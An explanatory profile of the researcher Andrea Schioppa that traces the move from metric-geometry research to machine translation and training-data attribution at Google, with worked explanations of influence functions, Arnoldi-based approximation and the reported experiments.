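# Andrea Schioppa: from metric geometry to training-data attribution at Google

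## Schioppa's career in outline and the idea of an influence function

Andrea Schioppa took a doctorate in geometry and later moved into machine learning. Schioppa has published from Google on training-data attribution, the task of estimating which training examples caused a model's behaviour and by how much. Much of that work concerns influence functions, which are formulas that estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics, and a little calculus is enough to follow it.

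Title pages, acknowledgements and catalogue entries supply nearly all the dates in Schioppa's career, so some of the steps between them are inferences.

### New York, Zurich, Amsterdam, Google

Schioppa received a Ph.D. from New York University in 2014. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andrea Schioppa* page gives the adviser as Bruce Alan Kleiner and the dissertation title as "Derivations and Alberti representations". Kleiner is a professor at the university's Courant Institute, and the Simons Foundation's *Bruce Kleiner* profile lists Kleiner's fields as geometric analysis, geometric group theory and geometric topology. A paper with the same title, *Derivations and Alberti representations* (2013), was online by November 2013. It is about calculus on metric measure spaces, which are sets with a distance between points and a way to assign size to subsets.

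Schioppa next held a postdoctoral post at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. In *Metric Currents and Alberti representations*, Schioppa (2014) thanks the "ETH Zurich Postdoctoral Fellowship Program", which a European Union scheme co-funded, for support while revising the paper, and adds that the mathematics dates from the doctoral years in New York. The journal version came out in October 2016, so the fellowship began before then. Marchese and Schioppa (2016) acknowledge the same fellowship in *Lipschitz functions with prescribed blowups at many points*, which gives Schioppa's address as the ETH mathematics department. They revised that paper after first posting it in December 2016, so the address does not establish when the post began or ended.

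Schioppa seems to have stopped writing new geometry papers soon afterwards. The *Andrea Schioppa* page on the MaRDI portal, a German catalogue of mathematical research, has thirteen distinct titles dated from March 2014 to June 2019, though the list is marked as incomplete. The June 2019 entry is only the journal version of the paper with Marchese. The last entry with no journal listed is from March 2017.

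By October 2018 Schioppa was in Amsterdam, the address given on Schioppa (2018), *Optimality of the final model found via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a solo paper on a standard method for training models. The paper lists no employer or university. Ten months later Schioppa (2019), in *Learning to Transport with Neural Networks*, mentioned "my work in E-Commerce", which included measuring a product's effect when the company could not randomly assign customers to it. Schioppa used optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, to build comparable groups of customers who had and had not adopted the product.

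The company was probably Booking.com, a travel-booking company based in Amsterdam. In *Distributed Function Minimization in Apache Spark*, Schioppa (2019) links to a post on Booking.com's data science blog and describes it as one "which we co-authored". The post compared machine-learning libraries on a regression problem relevant to an e-commerce company. A co-author of a company's technical blog usually works there, but Schioppa did not name the employer in either 2019 paper, and no source found confirms the job.

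Schioppa's Google affiliation is better documented. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) lists all its authors under Google Research, and a footnote identifies Schioppa as a "Google AI Resident", a title from the company's research training programme. No other Google job title turned up. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, May 2023) also gives Schioppa's affiliation as Google Research. Residencies are temporary, so Schioppa had presumably moved to another role by then.

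A new affiliation on a paper published after April 2023 may reflect a reorganisation at Google rather than a new job. That month, Google merged its Brain team, then part of Google Research, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind.

A search found neither when Schioppa joined Google nor Schioppa's current post. Schioppa must have joined between August 2019, the date of the e-commerce remark, and December 2021. *Andrea Schioppa*, a bibliography of computing papers, has 11 entries from 2018 to 2024 but none for 2020, so it does not narrow this range much. It shares no titles with the MaRDI list, so identifying the geometer with the Google researcher is another inference. The inference is reasonably safe because the name matches and the 2019 transport paper discusses optimal transport on general metric spaces, which is close to the subject of the thesis.

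### From deleting an example to a formula

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the data. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and training lowers the average loss over all the examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters.

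Suppose someone wants to know what a training example z did to the model's performance on a test example z′. The direct method is to delete z, train again and compare the loss at z′ before and after. In the 2021 paper Schioppa and colleagues call the result the true influence, a definition they take from the statisticians Cook and Weisberg:

true influence = (loss at z′ after training without z) − (loss at z′ after training with z)

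A positive number means that z helped, since the loss is higher without it. Retraining once for every example is infeasible when there are millions of them. The influence function replaces the deletion with a small change in z's weight in the training loss, so the effect can be estimated using calculus.

Let L(θ) be the average loss at parameters θ, and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on z alone. In the 2023 paper, Schioppa and colleagues express the change in z's weight as a perturbed loss, L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ), where ε is the extra weight on z. Each of the n training examples has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes z from the loss.

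At the trained parameters the gradient of L is zero, assuming that training has run to the end. Now add a little weight to z. The new term contributes a gradient of ε∇ℓ(z), and the parameters must shift by some amount δ to bring the total back to zero. A shift of δ changes the gradient of L by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. Setting Hδ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0 gives

δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The effect on the test example is then slope times distance: multiply δ by the gradient at z′. Leaving out the factor −ε gives the formula in the form that *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses:

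I(z′, z) = ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Papers differ on the sign and scaling of I. Here, adding weight ε to z changes the loss at z′ by about −ε·I(z′, z). Deleting z means ε = −1/n, so the loss changes by about +I(z′, z)/n. A positive I therefore marks a helpful example, as in the definition of true influence.

The inverse Hessian converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. If the loss has curvature 10 in some direction, a gradient of 1 moves the parameters by 0.1 for each unit of ε. If the curvature is 0.1, the same gradient moves them by 10. Nearly flat directions can therefore dominate the estimate, and a small error in measuring their curvature makes the estimate much less accurate.

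### The mean of five numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The model has a single parameter θ, which is its guess for every number, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model has θ = 4.

The gradient on an example x is θ − x, which for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. Deleting 10 corresponds to ε = −1/5, and the formula predicts a shift of (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. Actually deleting it leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5.

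The gap arises because the influence function approximates a curve by its tangent. Here, with extra weight ε on the number 10, the best parameter is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which differs from 4 by 6ε/(1 + ε). The influence estimate leaves out the denominator and gives 6ε. Deleting the number 10 corresponds to ε = −0.2, so the estimated shift is −1.2, while the true shift is −1.2/0.8 = −1.5. In terms of the Hessian, the number 10 supplied a fifth of the total curvature. Deleting it reduces the curvature, so the same gradient produces a larger shift, but the formula still uses the old curvature.

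Repeating the calculation for each number gives the following.

| Number deleted | True shift of the mean | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

Every estimate is four fifths of the true value, so the estimates rank the examples correctly but are too small in magnitude. For n numbers the factor is (n − 1)/n, so the error is a tenth of a percent when n is 1,000. The factor is the same in every row only because every example has the same curvature. In a neural network, curvature differs between examples, so the ranking can also be wrong.

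Estimating the change in loss on a test example from the change in the parameter adds a second approximation. Suppose the test example is a new observation of 2. At θ = 4 its loss and gradient are both 2, so I = 2 × 1 × (−6) = −12, and the predicted change in loss from deleting 10 is −12/5 = −2.4. The true loss after deletion is ½(2.5 − 2)² = 0.125, a change of −1.875. The estimate has the correct sign, because including 10 made the model worse at predicting 2. But it treats the loss as a straight line in θ and ignores its curvature, so it implies a final loss of −0.4, even though a squared error cannot be negative.

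### From statistics to neural networks

Statisticians developed influence functions for models such as linear regression, where one odd observation can tilt the whole fit, and Cook and Weisberg published a book on them in 1982. In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed using them in modern machine learning to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. Schioppa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this is useful in practice because training sets have become too large for people to check. Text crawled from the web for machine translation is noisy, and paid annotators make labeling mistakes. If a method can identify the training examples behind a bad prediction, people can inspect those examples.

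Influence functions are harder to compute for a neural network than for the mean, partly because of the size of the Hessian. For the mean, the Hessian is a single number, while for a model with p parameters it has p² entries. At 300 million parameters, the upper end of what Schioppa and colleagues tested in 2021, that is 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, or about 360 petabytes at four bytes each. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* notes that forming the Hessian explicitly is impractical unless the model is small or one considers only a few layers.

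The other difficulty is that Koh and Liang's derivation requires a loss that is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, at least near the trained parameters. The loss for the mean is a bowl with one lowest point, so any sensible training method ends there, with or without the number 10. A neural network's loss is not strictly convex, and Schioppa and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that training usually ends near a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Even if the formula correctly locates a nearby solution for the reweighted data, a new training run may end up somewhere else.

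## From proofs about metric spaces to numerical experiments, 2013 to 2019

### Derivatives without coordinates

A derivative measures how fast a function changes in some direction. On the plane, the coordinates supply the directions, but a general metric measure space has only distances and sizes. Schioppa's thesis work is about what a direction could be in such a space, and whether the space has any.

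*Derivations and Alberti representations* concerns Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function on Euclidean space has a derivative almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of size zero. Jeff Cheeger extended the theorem in 1999 to a class of metric spaces, and mathematicians now use the term "differentiability space" for any space where the extended theorem holds. Schioppa works with much more general measures, including many for which the theorem fails.

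The paper connects two earlier ideas. The first is algebraic. A derivation, a notion due to Nik Weaver, is a linear operation D that takes a bounded Lipschitz function f and returns a bounded function Df, which plays the role of a partial derivative. It has to obey the product rule

D(fg) = f·Dg + g·Df

and a continuity condition. If functions fₙ converge to f at every point, and one Lipschitz constant works for all of them, then Dfₙ must converge to Df in an averaged sense.

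The other idea is geometric. An Alberti representation writes a measure μ as an average of measures on pieces of curves:

μ = ∫ ν_γ dP(γ)

Here γ is a curve fragment, a copy of part of the number line that may have many gaps. P is a probability distribution over fragments, and ν_γ is a measure along γ that gives no weight to sets of zero length. Fragments are needed because some spaces contain no unbroken curve of finite length.

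The unit square shows how an Alberti representation gives a derivation. The area of any region in the square is the average, over all heights y, of the length of the region's horizontal slice at that height, so the horizontal lines form an Alberti representation of area. Along each line, a Lipschitz function f depends only on x and has an ordinary derivative at almost every point. Together, these derivatives give ∂f/∂x, which is a derivation. For example, if f = x²y, then ∂f/∂x = 2xy. Vertical lines give ∂f/∂y in the same way.

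Schioppa proved that averaging derivatives along the fragments of an Alberti representation always produces a derivation, provided that the fragments share a Lipschitz bound. Conversely, if finitely many derivations generate all the rest, with coefficients that may vary from point to point, then every derivation comes from an Alberti representation of the measure or of its restriction to a subset. Without that assumption, the derivations that come from Alberti representations still approximate all the others. The match is not one-to-one, because many families of fragments give the same derivation.

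A measure with no Alberti representation therefore has no derivation except zero. One example is the measure on the interval from 0 to 1 that puts all its mass at the midpoint. It has no representation because no fragment's measure gives weight to a single point. The obvious candidate for a derivation, the slope at the midpoint, fails the continuity condition. Let f(x) = x, and let fₙ be the same function with a flat stretch of width 1/n around the midpoint. The fₙ converge to f and their slopes never exceed 1, but each fₙ has slope 0 at the midpoint, where f has slope 1.

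Schioppa also gives an intermediate case, the plane with the distance |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|^½. Two points normally 0.01 apart vertically are 0.1 apart under this distance, and vertical segments have infinite length. Some very jagged functions of y become Lipschitz, so no measure makes the plane a differentiability space. With ordinary area as the measure, Lipschitz functions still have a derivative in x almost everywhere.

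One application sharpened a result by Stephen Keith about the largest change in a function f within distance r of a point, divided by r. As r shrinks, this ratio may keep oscillating between a lower and an upper limit. Keith had shown that a space is a differentiability space if the upper limit is never more than a constant times the lower one and the measure satisfies a standard growth condition. Schioppa proved that, under these conditions, the two limits are equal almost everywhere.

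In their later paper, Marchese and Schioppa studied whether a function can be found with prescribed gradients. They considered any measure of finite total mass on an open region of Euclidean space, and any measurable choice of a gradient at each point. They proved that some continuously differentiable function has exactly those gradients outside a set of arbitrarily small measure. Giovanni Alberti had proved this for ordinary volume in 1991.

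### Two strange spaces

Cheeger's theorem applies to PI spaces, which satisfy the growth condition and a Poincaré inequality. The inequality bounds how much a function can vary over a ball by its average slope there, and it requires many curves between points. The number of independent derivatives on a PI space is called its analytic dimension. One might expect this to equal the topological dimension, which is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface.

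In *PI spaces with analytic dimension 1 and arbitrary topological dimension*, Kleiner and Schioppa (2015) constructed, for every n, a PI space with topological dimension n but analytic dimension 1, meaning that it has only one independent derivative. All earlier examples with analytic dimension 1 also had topological dimension 1.

For n = 2, the construction begins with the plane cut into rectangles, for instance 1/4 wide and 1/300 high. Certain vertical edges are then glued to the edge directly above them, and the same gluing is repeated at every scale. A path that runs horizontally into a glued edge can continue in the next row, so it can climb without ever moving vertically. Horizontal slopes therefore control the whole function:

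f(q) − f(p) = Df(p)·(x(q) − x(p)) + an error that shrinks faster than the distance from p to q

The gluing removes the vertical derivative but does not flatten the space into a curve.

The other example settled a conjecture about differentiability spaces. Every known one was, up to a set of measure zero, a countable union of pieces of PI spaces, and Cheeger, Kleiner and Schioppa (2015) asked whether this always holds in *Infinitesimal structure of differentiability spaces, and metric differentiation*. Schioppa later wrote that the question came from Kleiner. Schioppa (2016) showed that the answer is no in *An example of a differentiability space which is PI-unrectifiable*.

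Schioppa starts with a cube of side 1 and replaces the middle cube, of side 1/3, with two copies glued along their common boundary. The shortest path between the centres of the two copies goes out to the boundary and back in, a distance of 1/3. Schioppa instead sets the distance between the centres to only 1/(4n), with n at least 26, although no curve that short joins them. He then repeats the construction inside smaller and smaller cubes, slowly increasing n. Under magnification, almost every point has a neighbourhood that can look disconnected, which never happens at typical points of a PI space.

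The hard part was proving that Lipschitz functions still have derivatives. The usual proofs join nearby points by short curves and add up slopes along them, but here some nearby points have no short curve between them. Schioppa showed that at small enough scales a Lipschitz function takes nearly equal values at the paired centres. The difference shrinks faster than the distance between them, so the jumps don't prevent the function from having a derivative. The argument works for functions with values in ℓ², the standard infinite-dimensional Euclidean space, but fails for some other infinite-dimensional targets.

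In the acknowledgements, Schioppa writes that the work is "based on numerical experiments" in Python and R, which is unusual for a paper in pure geometry. The experiments computed sums of Jones' β-numbers, which measure departure from straightness at different scales, for randomly sampled Lipschitz functions. So Schioppa was already using programming to look for a theorem before moving into industry.

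The paper never appeared in a journal, but mathematicians still study its example. Bate and Wald (2025), in *Shortcut Laakso spaces, pure PI unrectifiability and differentiability of Lipschitz functions*, call it "remarkable, and unfortunately unpublished". They noticed that Schioppa's space becomes an ordinary PI space if distance is measured along curves, and that shortening the distances between chosen pairs of points recovers the original space. They generalized this method to construct examples of dimension 1, which answered the first open question in Schioppa's paper. Caamano, Eriksson-Bique and Soultanis (2026), in *Embeddability and rectifiability of Lipschitz differentiability spaces*, proved that Schioppa's space cannot be mapped into ℓ², or into any of a wide class of similar spaces, with only bounded distortion of distances. Their proof uses another of Schioppa's constructions.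 They leave open whether ℓ²-valued Lipschitz functions have derivatives on every differentiability space, as they do on all the known examples.

### The last step of stochastic gradient descent

In the 2018 paper, Schioppa turned to stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by taking small steps to lower the loss, each in the direction opposite to a gradient computed from a random sample of the data. Schioppa asked whether the loss at the final parameters is close to its minimum with high probability. The only results Schioppa had found were about expected values or required extra assumptions.

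The paper covers convex losses, which are bowl-shaped but may have kinks or a flat bottom. For these, a standard argument handles the average of all the parameters visited during training. Let u* be the best parameters, η the step size and G a bound on the size of the gradient. If the gradients are exact, each step satisfies

2η(f(uₜ) − f(u*)) ≤ ‖uₜ − u*‖² − ‖uₜ₊₁ − u*‖² + η²G²

Summing over T steps cancels nearly all the distances and leaves

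average excess loss ≤ ‖u₁ − u*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

A step size of order 1/√T makes the right-hand side shrink like 1/√T, so reaching an error of ε takes about ε⁻² steps. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the averaged parameters is no higher than the average of the losses. Random gradients add noise, but much of it cancels in the sum.

None of this controls the final point, since the last value can be bad even when the average is low. For example, if f(u) = |u| and the parameter starts at 0.05 and moves in steps of 0.1, it jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Over an even number of points, the average is exactly 0, the minimum, but the parameter never reaches it. With random gradients, noise from the most recent steps also affects the final point.

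Schioppa proved that after order ε⁻⁶ steps, the loss at the final parameters is within order ε log(1/ε) of the minimum, with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The averaged parameters achieve an error of the same order after ε⁻² steps. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the final parameters take a million steps and the averaged parameters take a hundred. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, which rules out kinks in the loss, the final parameters need order ε⁻⁴ steps.

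The theorem is about a modified algorithm, in which Schioppa adds a small random shift before computing each gradient to smooth out the kinks. Ordinary projected descent moves the parameters back into the allowed region after every step. This operation is not linear and interferes with taking averages, so Schioppa instead penalizes leaving the region and projects only at the end. He then uses a strengthened version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, to show that the accumulated noise stays small at all steps simultaneously.

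The ε⁻⁶ is an upper bound, and the final point may need far fewer steps. Schioppa conjectured that adapting the step size to the current gradient could reduce the number to about ε⁻² log(1/ε), and marked the place in the proof that needed improving. The paper has no experiments, and it assumes convexity, which excludes neural networks. Schioppa took up the training of neural networks in 2023.

### Learning to move one distribution onto another

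The first 2019 paper is almost entirely experimental. Part of its background is the e-commerce work, where Schioppa used optimal transport to match customers who had adopted a product with customers who had not. The two groups may already differ in other ways, so a plain comparison mixes the product's effect with those differences. Optimal transport can pair customers across the groups to minimize total dissimilarity, but it can only balance recorded characteristics. Schioppa writes that this increased statistical power in many cases, but gives no data.

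The experiments compare ways of training a neural network to act as a transport map, a rule that sends each point of one distribution to a point of another. Schioppa tried many methods on one simple problem, in which the source is a uniform disc of radius 1 and the target is four discs of radius ½ centred at (±1, ±1). The best map has to cut the disc into pieces, so it is not smooth.

The methods fall into four families:

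- Flow methods move the points until they match the target on chosen statistics, such as means and covariances, or averages of Gaussian bumps placed on a grid.
- Adversarial training uses a second network that looks for differences between the moved points and the target, while the first network tries to remove them.
- Dual methods, which Schioppa took from Seguy and colleagues, first learn two auxiliary functions called potentials and then derive the map from them.
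- Supervised methods solve the transport problem on small batches with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative procedure, and train a network to reproduce the answers.

Schioppa computed a reference solution on 1,000 sampled points and scored each map by the mean squared distance between its outputs and those of the reference. The table gives the lowest error among 50 snapshots of each training run, and the standard deviation of the error in the snapshots after that.

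| Method | Lowest error | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dual, entropic regularisation | 0.15 | 0.021 |
| Dual, squared regularisation | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| Supervised, learning the map | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| Flow, Gaussian bumps plus transport cost | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| Supervised, learning the potentials | 0.18 | 0.082 |
| Supervised, learning a transport plan | 0.29 | 0.030 |
| Flow, Gaussian bumps alone | 0.31 | 0.019 |
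| Adversarial, best setting | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| Flow, means and covariances | 0.44 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, penalty multiplied by 100 | 0.71 | 0.188 |

An error of 0.15 means a typical miss of about 0.39, which is large next to target discs of radius ½. The top five scores are too close to rank, especially since each comes from the best moment of a run. The methods differ more clearly in speed. On a laptop, the supervised map reached its best snapshot in about 73 seconds, compared with 95 for the faster dual method and 123 for the Gaussian flow. The supervised map's error fluctuated a lot afterwards, and Schioppa suggested checking periodically against a reference map to decide when to stop.

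Adversarial training did badly and was very sensitive to its settings. Giving the second network more steps per round raised the lowest error from 0.37 to 0.49, and clipping its gradients, a common remedy, changed nothing. With the penalty multiplied by 100, the error rose steadily after the first quarter of training. Even in the best run, the second network eventually stopped distinguishing the moved points from the target, and the points collapsed into part of the four discs. Schioppa then dropped the approach. The failure is striking on such a simple two-dimensional problem, but it doesn't establish that the approach would fail on others.

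### A billion parameters on borrowed machines

The second 2019 paper describes distfom, an open-source library for minimising functions whose values and gradients take a lot of computation. Schioppa built it on Apache Spark, a system that spreads a computation over many machines. The original motivation was again optimal transport, where the table of costs between all pairs of points quickly becomes enormous. Schioppa wanted to use machines that the owner could reclaim at any moment, which cost 80% less on Google's cloud at the time, and Spark can recover when a machine disappears.

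Spark's own machine-learning library copied all of a model's parameters to every worker. Schioppa's library splits both the parameters and the data into blocks and arranges them in a grid, so that each cell handles one block of parameters and one block of examples. Its main minimisation method is L-BFGS, which steps in the direction −H∇f, where H approximates the inverse Hessian. L-BFGS works from a short history of recent gradients instead of storing the full matrix. The influence formula also multiplies an inverse Hessian by a gradient.

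Schioppa ran three tests on synthetic data, meant to show that the library could handle large problems rather than to benchmark it against other software. The first was a regression with a billion parameters and five batches of 100 million examples. Each evaluation of the loss and gradient took about five and a half minutes. The second, a classification problem with 500 million parameters, took about 1.8 hours per evaluation, and Schioppa suspected that network traffic was slowing it down. The third was a transport problem with 250,000 points on each side, in 55 dimensions. Its cost table has 62.5 billion entries, about 156 times as many as in the earlier work Schioppa cites for comparison. L-BFGS met the stopping criterion in ten iterations.

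Schioppa does not describe these papers as steps from geometry to machine learning, so any link between them is an interpretation. The clearest link is measure theory, since the thesis work breaks measures into curves and the transport papers move one measure onto another. Schioppa also notes that the 2018 proof takes its smoothing step from real analysis. The later work on optimisation and large computations is closer to what Schioppa would need at Google.

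## Machine translation at Google and a faster way to compute influence

### Three papers on translation

Schioppa's early work at Google covered machine translation as well as influence functions. *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions* (Schioppa, Vilar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to control a translation's length, its politeness and how closely it follows the word order of the source. The model learns one vector for each attribute, multiplies it by an adjustable number, and adds the result to the encoded source sentence. The usual method puts a tag in front of the sentence, which allows only a few fixed levels. The vectors controlled length more finely than tags did. When Schioppa and colleagues supplied the attributes of the human translation, the best English-to-Japanese score rose from 15.1 to 18.0 BLEU, which measures overlap with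 a reference translation on a scale up to 100.

In *Stacking Diverse Architectures to Improve Machine Translation*, Schioppa and Kalchbrenner (2023) modified the Transformer, the standard architecture for language tasks. A Transformer repeats one kind of layer built on self-attention, which relates every word in a sentence to every other. Their model, Lasagna, starts with layers that need less computation because they relate only neighbouring words, and uses self-attention only in the last three layers of the part that processes the source text. It scored up to 0.9 BLEU higher than the Transformer and translated up to 30, 40 or 60% faster, depending on how it generated the text.

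The third paper is about training general language models. In *Cross-Lingual Supervision improves Large Language Models Pre-training*, Schioppa, Garcia and Firat (2023) mixed translated sentence pairs into the ordinary training text. One run of their larger model took five days on 256 cores of Google's AI chips, so trying many fixed mixtures was impractical. Instead, they used an algorithm that adjusted the mixture during training according to how much each kind of data had recently reduced the loss. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, exact-match accuracy on questions asked in one language about a text in another rose from 14% to 26%.

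### From the translation group to influence functions

There is no known first-hand account of why Schioppa took up influence functions, so what follows is inferred from the papers. Schioppa wrote the 2021 translation paper with Artem Sokolov, David Vilar and Katja Filippova. Sokolov and Vilar also co-wrote *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, which came out about a month later, so the two projects probably overlapped.

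Sokolov and Vilar were already working on how to choose the data a translation system learns from. In a 2021 paper with Julia Kreutzer, they used multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by trial which option works best, to choose among domains and languages during training. Schioppa's pre-training paper adapts their method. The influence paper also cites the 2021 paper when suggesting that influence scores could help decide whether a model should see easy or hard examples first. A shared interest in training data is therefore the most likely link between the two lines of work.

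Polina Zablotskaia, the second author of the influence paper, was not on the translation paper. She and Filippova later joined Schioppa on a study of the limits of influence functions (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023).

Behrooz Ghorbani and Mukund Sundararajan gave feedback on the influence paper, according to its acknowledgements. Ghorbani had co-written a 2019 study that applied a procedure closely related to Schioppa's to the Hessians of neural networks. Sundararajan was a co-author of TracIn, a rival attribution method that does not use the Hessian and instead adds up products of gradients from several points in training.

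### Why the inverse is out of reach

The influence formula requires the inverse Hessian, but for a model with 300 million parameters even the Hessian is too large to store. Standard methods invert a matrix with p rows in about p³ operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ for this model. A machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 860 years.

A computer can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without storing H, though. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and the cost of computing it grows with p, not p². Koh and Liang used these products in a procedure called LiSSA, which approximates H⁻¹v by repeating

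next estimate = v + (I − H) × current estimate

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose H is just the number 0.5 and v is 1. The right answer is 2, and the estimates go 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875. If H is 0.01, the right answer is 100, but after 100 repetitions the estimate has only reached about 64. So LiSSA is slow in exactly the flat directions where the inverse is largest.

LiSSA also has to start again for every new gradient. With ten repetitions per example, a million examples need ten million Hessian products. Schioppa and colleagues write that the full-length vectors also took up so much memory that LiSSA had to estimate the Hessian from a single training example at each repetition, which made it less accurate.

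### How a gradient shrinks to ten numbers

The 2021 method does the expensive work once. It relies on eigenvectors, the directions in which the Hessian only stretches. The amount of stretch is the eigenvalue λ, which is the curvature in that direction. Along an eigenvector, inverting the Hessian just means dividing by λ. If gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the components of the two gradients along the i-th eigenvector, the influence is

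I(z′, z) = g′₁g₁/λ₁ + g′₂g₂/λ₂ + …

with one term for every parameter in the model. Schioppa and colleagues keep only the terms with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, and find them by Arnoldi iteration:

1. Start with a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly. Each product exaggerates the most curved directions. With eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, the vector (1, 1, 1) becomes (10, 1, 0.1) and then (100, 1, 0.01).
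2. After each product, subtract whatever lies along the earlier vectors and rescale the rest to length 1. The paper uses 200 products, which give about 200 mutually perpendicular vectors.
3. Record how H acts on these vectors in a table of about 200 by 200, and compute the table's eigenvalues with ordinary software. The largest ones approximate the largest eigenvalues of H.
4. Keep the top 10 to 100 and convert their eigenvectors back into directions in the model's parameter space.

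*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that for symmetric matrices, such as Hessians, the procedure is also called Lanczos iteration. The method now requires only each training example's slope along each kept direction. Automatic differentiation can compute those slopes directly, so the full gradient never has to be in memory and the computer can process many examples at once.

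For the model with 300 million parameters, a gradient at four bytes per number takes 1.2 gigabytes. Projecting it onto ten directions reduces it to ten numbers, or 40 bytes. For a million training examples, the full gradients would take 1.2 petabytes and the projected ones 40 megabytes. The ten directions take 12 gigabytes, and the 200 working vectors take 240 gigabytes while Arnoldi is running, so the team moved them out of the chip's memory. Arnoldi needs 200 Hessian products, each estimated from a batch of 512 examples, no matter how many examples are scored afterwards. On the largest model tested, a Vision Transformer of this size, the run took 15 hours on one four-core Google chip.

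### What the experiments found

Nobody knows the true influence of each example in a large training set, so the main test was indirect. Schioppa and colleagues corrupted some examples and ranked the data by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled example should score high, because the model can't predict its label from similar examples and has to memorise it.

They report two measures, both out of 100. AUC is the chance that a random corrupted example ranks above a random clean one, so random guessing scores 50. Average precision puts more weight on the top of the list, and random guessing scores the percentage of examples that are corrupted.

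The first model was a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had 3,000 parameters, few enough for the team to compute the exact Hessian. Arnoldi recovered the leading eigenvalues far more accurately than a projection onto random directions did. The team had also given 20% of the training images random labels. Arnoldi became better at finding these images as it kept more directions, and with enough directions it did better than the exact Hessian.

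On a digit-recognition network with 800,000 parameters, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to score the data. Arnoldi with ten directions took 353 seconds to prepare and 0.2 seconds to score. That made it about 14 times faster overall on this small dataset, and the advantage grows with the number of examples scored. LiSSA was more accurate, with an average precision of 95.0 compared with 84.0 for Arnoldi. TracIn with ten checkpoints reached 98.7 in 42 seconds.

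The most informative comparison is with random projection, which also shrinks gradients but uses random directions and no curvature information. It takes about as much compute per example, so any advantage for Arnoldi must come from its use of the Hessian.

| Model and number of directions | Arnoldi: AUC / average precision | Random projection: AUC / average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 | 95.0 / 84.0 | 97.2 / 87.7 |
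| Digits, 100 | 98.2 / 92.9 | 98.6 / 93.9 |
| Translation, 10 | 92.0 / 47.8 | 85.6 / 31.3 |
| Translation, 20 | 93.8 / 54.4 | 85.2 / 28.0 |
| Vision Transformer, 10 | 93.1 / 57.0 | 93.2 / 59.0 |
| Vision Transformer, 20 | 93.3 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 59.2 |

Arnoldi clearly outperforms the other methods only on translation. For that test, the team trained a Transformer on six million German-English sentence pairs, then took samples of 4,096 pairs and shuffled the English sides of 256 of them. Guessing which pairs were shuffled would give an average precision of about 6. Using only the last three decoder layers, a common shortcut, cut Arnoldi's score with 20 directions from 54.4 to 28.5.

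For the vision test, Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned the 300-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and gave 10% of the test images wrong labels. They report that Arnoldi won narrowly, and the best score, 64.4, came from applying Arnoldi to the top 10% of the parameters. But random projection had the higher average precision in four of the six settings they tested. They suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this model and benchmark.

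The largest experiment was closer to practical use. Paracrawl is a collection of 100 million German-English pairs gathered from the web, with many wrong languages, partial translations and near copies. Scoring ran at 2.2 million pairs an hour, or roughly 45 hours for the whole collection. The team then trained new translation models on the pairs with the lowest self-influence:

| Training data | BLEU |
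|---|---|
| Everything | 17.8 |
| Simple filtering rules | 22.6 |
| Cleanest 10% by random projection | 28.6 |
| Cleanest 10% by Arnoldi | 30.8 |
| Cleanest 1% by Arnoldi | 19.6 |

Filtering without any curvature information also achieves most of the gain over the filtering rules, and using the Hessian adds about two points. The 1% selection did badly because it was mostly very short phrases, such as "Statistik Schweiz" paired with "Statistics Switzerland". Arnoldi also improved data that was already clean. Using it to filter the output of the system that won a 2018 data-cleaning contest raised the score from 36.3 to 37.4.

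### The missing small eigenvalues

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects that Arnoldi keeps the eigenvalues that matter least to the influence, because the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian correspond to the smallest of its inverse. The method discards the small eigenvalues, which count most because the calculation divides by them.

If the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 0.1 and both gradients are (1, 1, 1), the full sum is 1/10 + 1/1 + 1/0.1 = 11.1. The terms for the two largest eigenvalues add up to 1.1, so an approximation that keeps only those terms loses about 90% of the influence.

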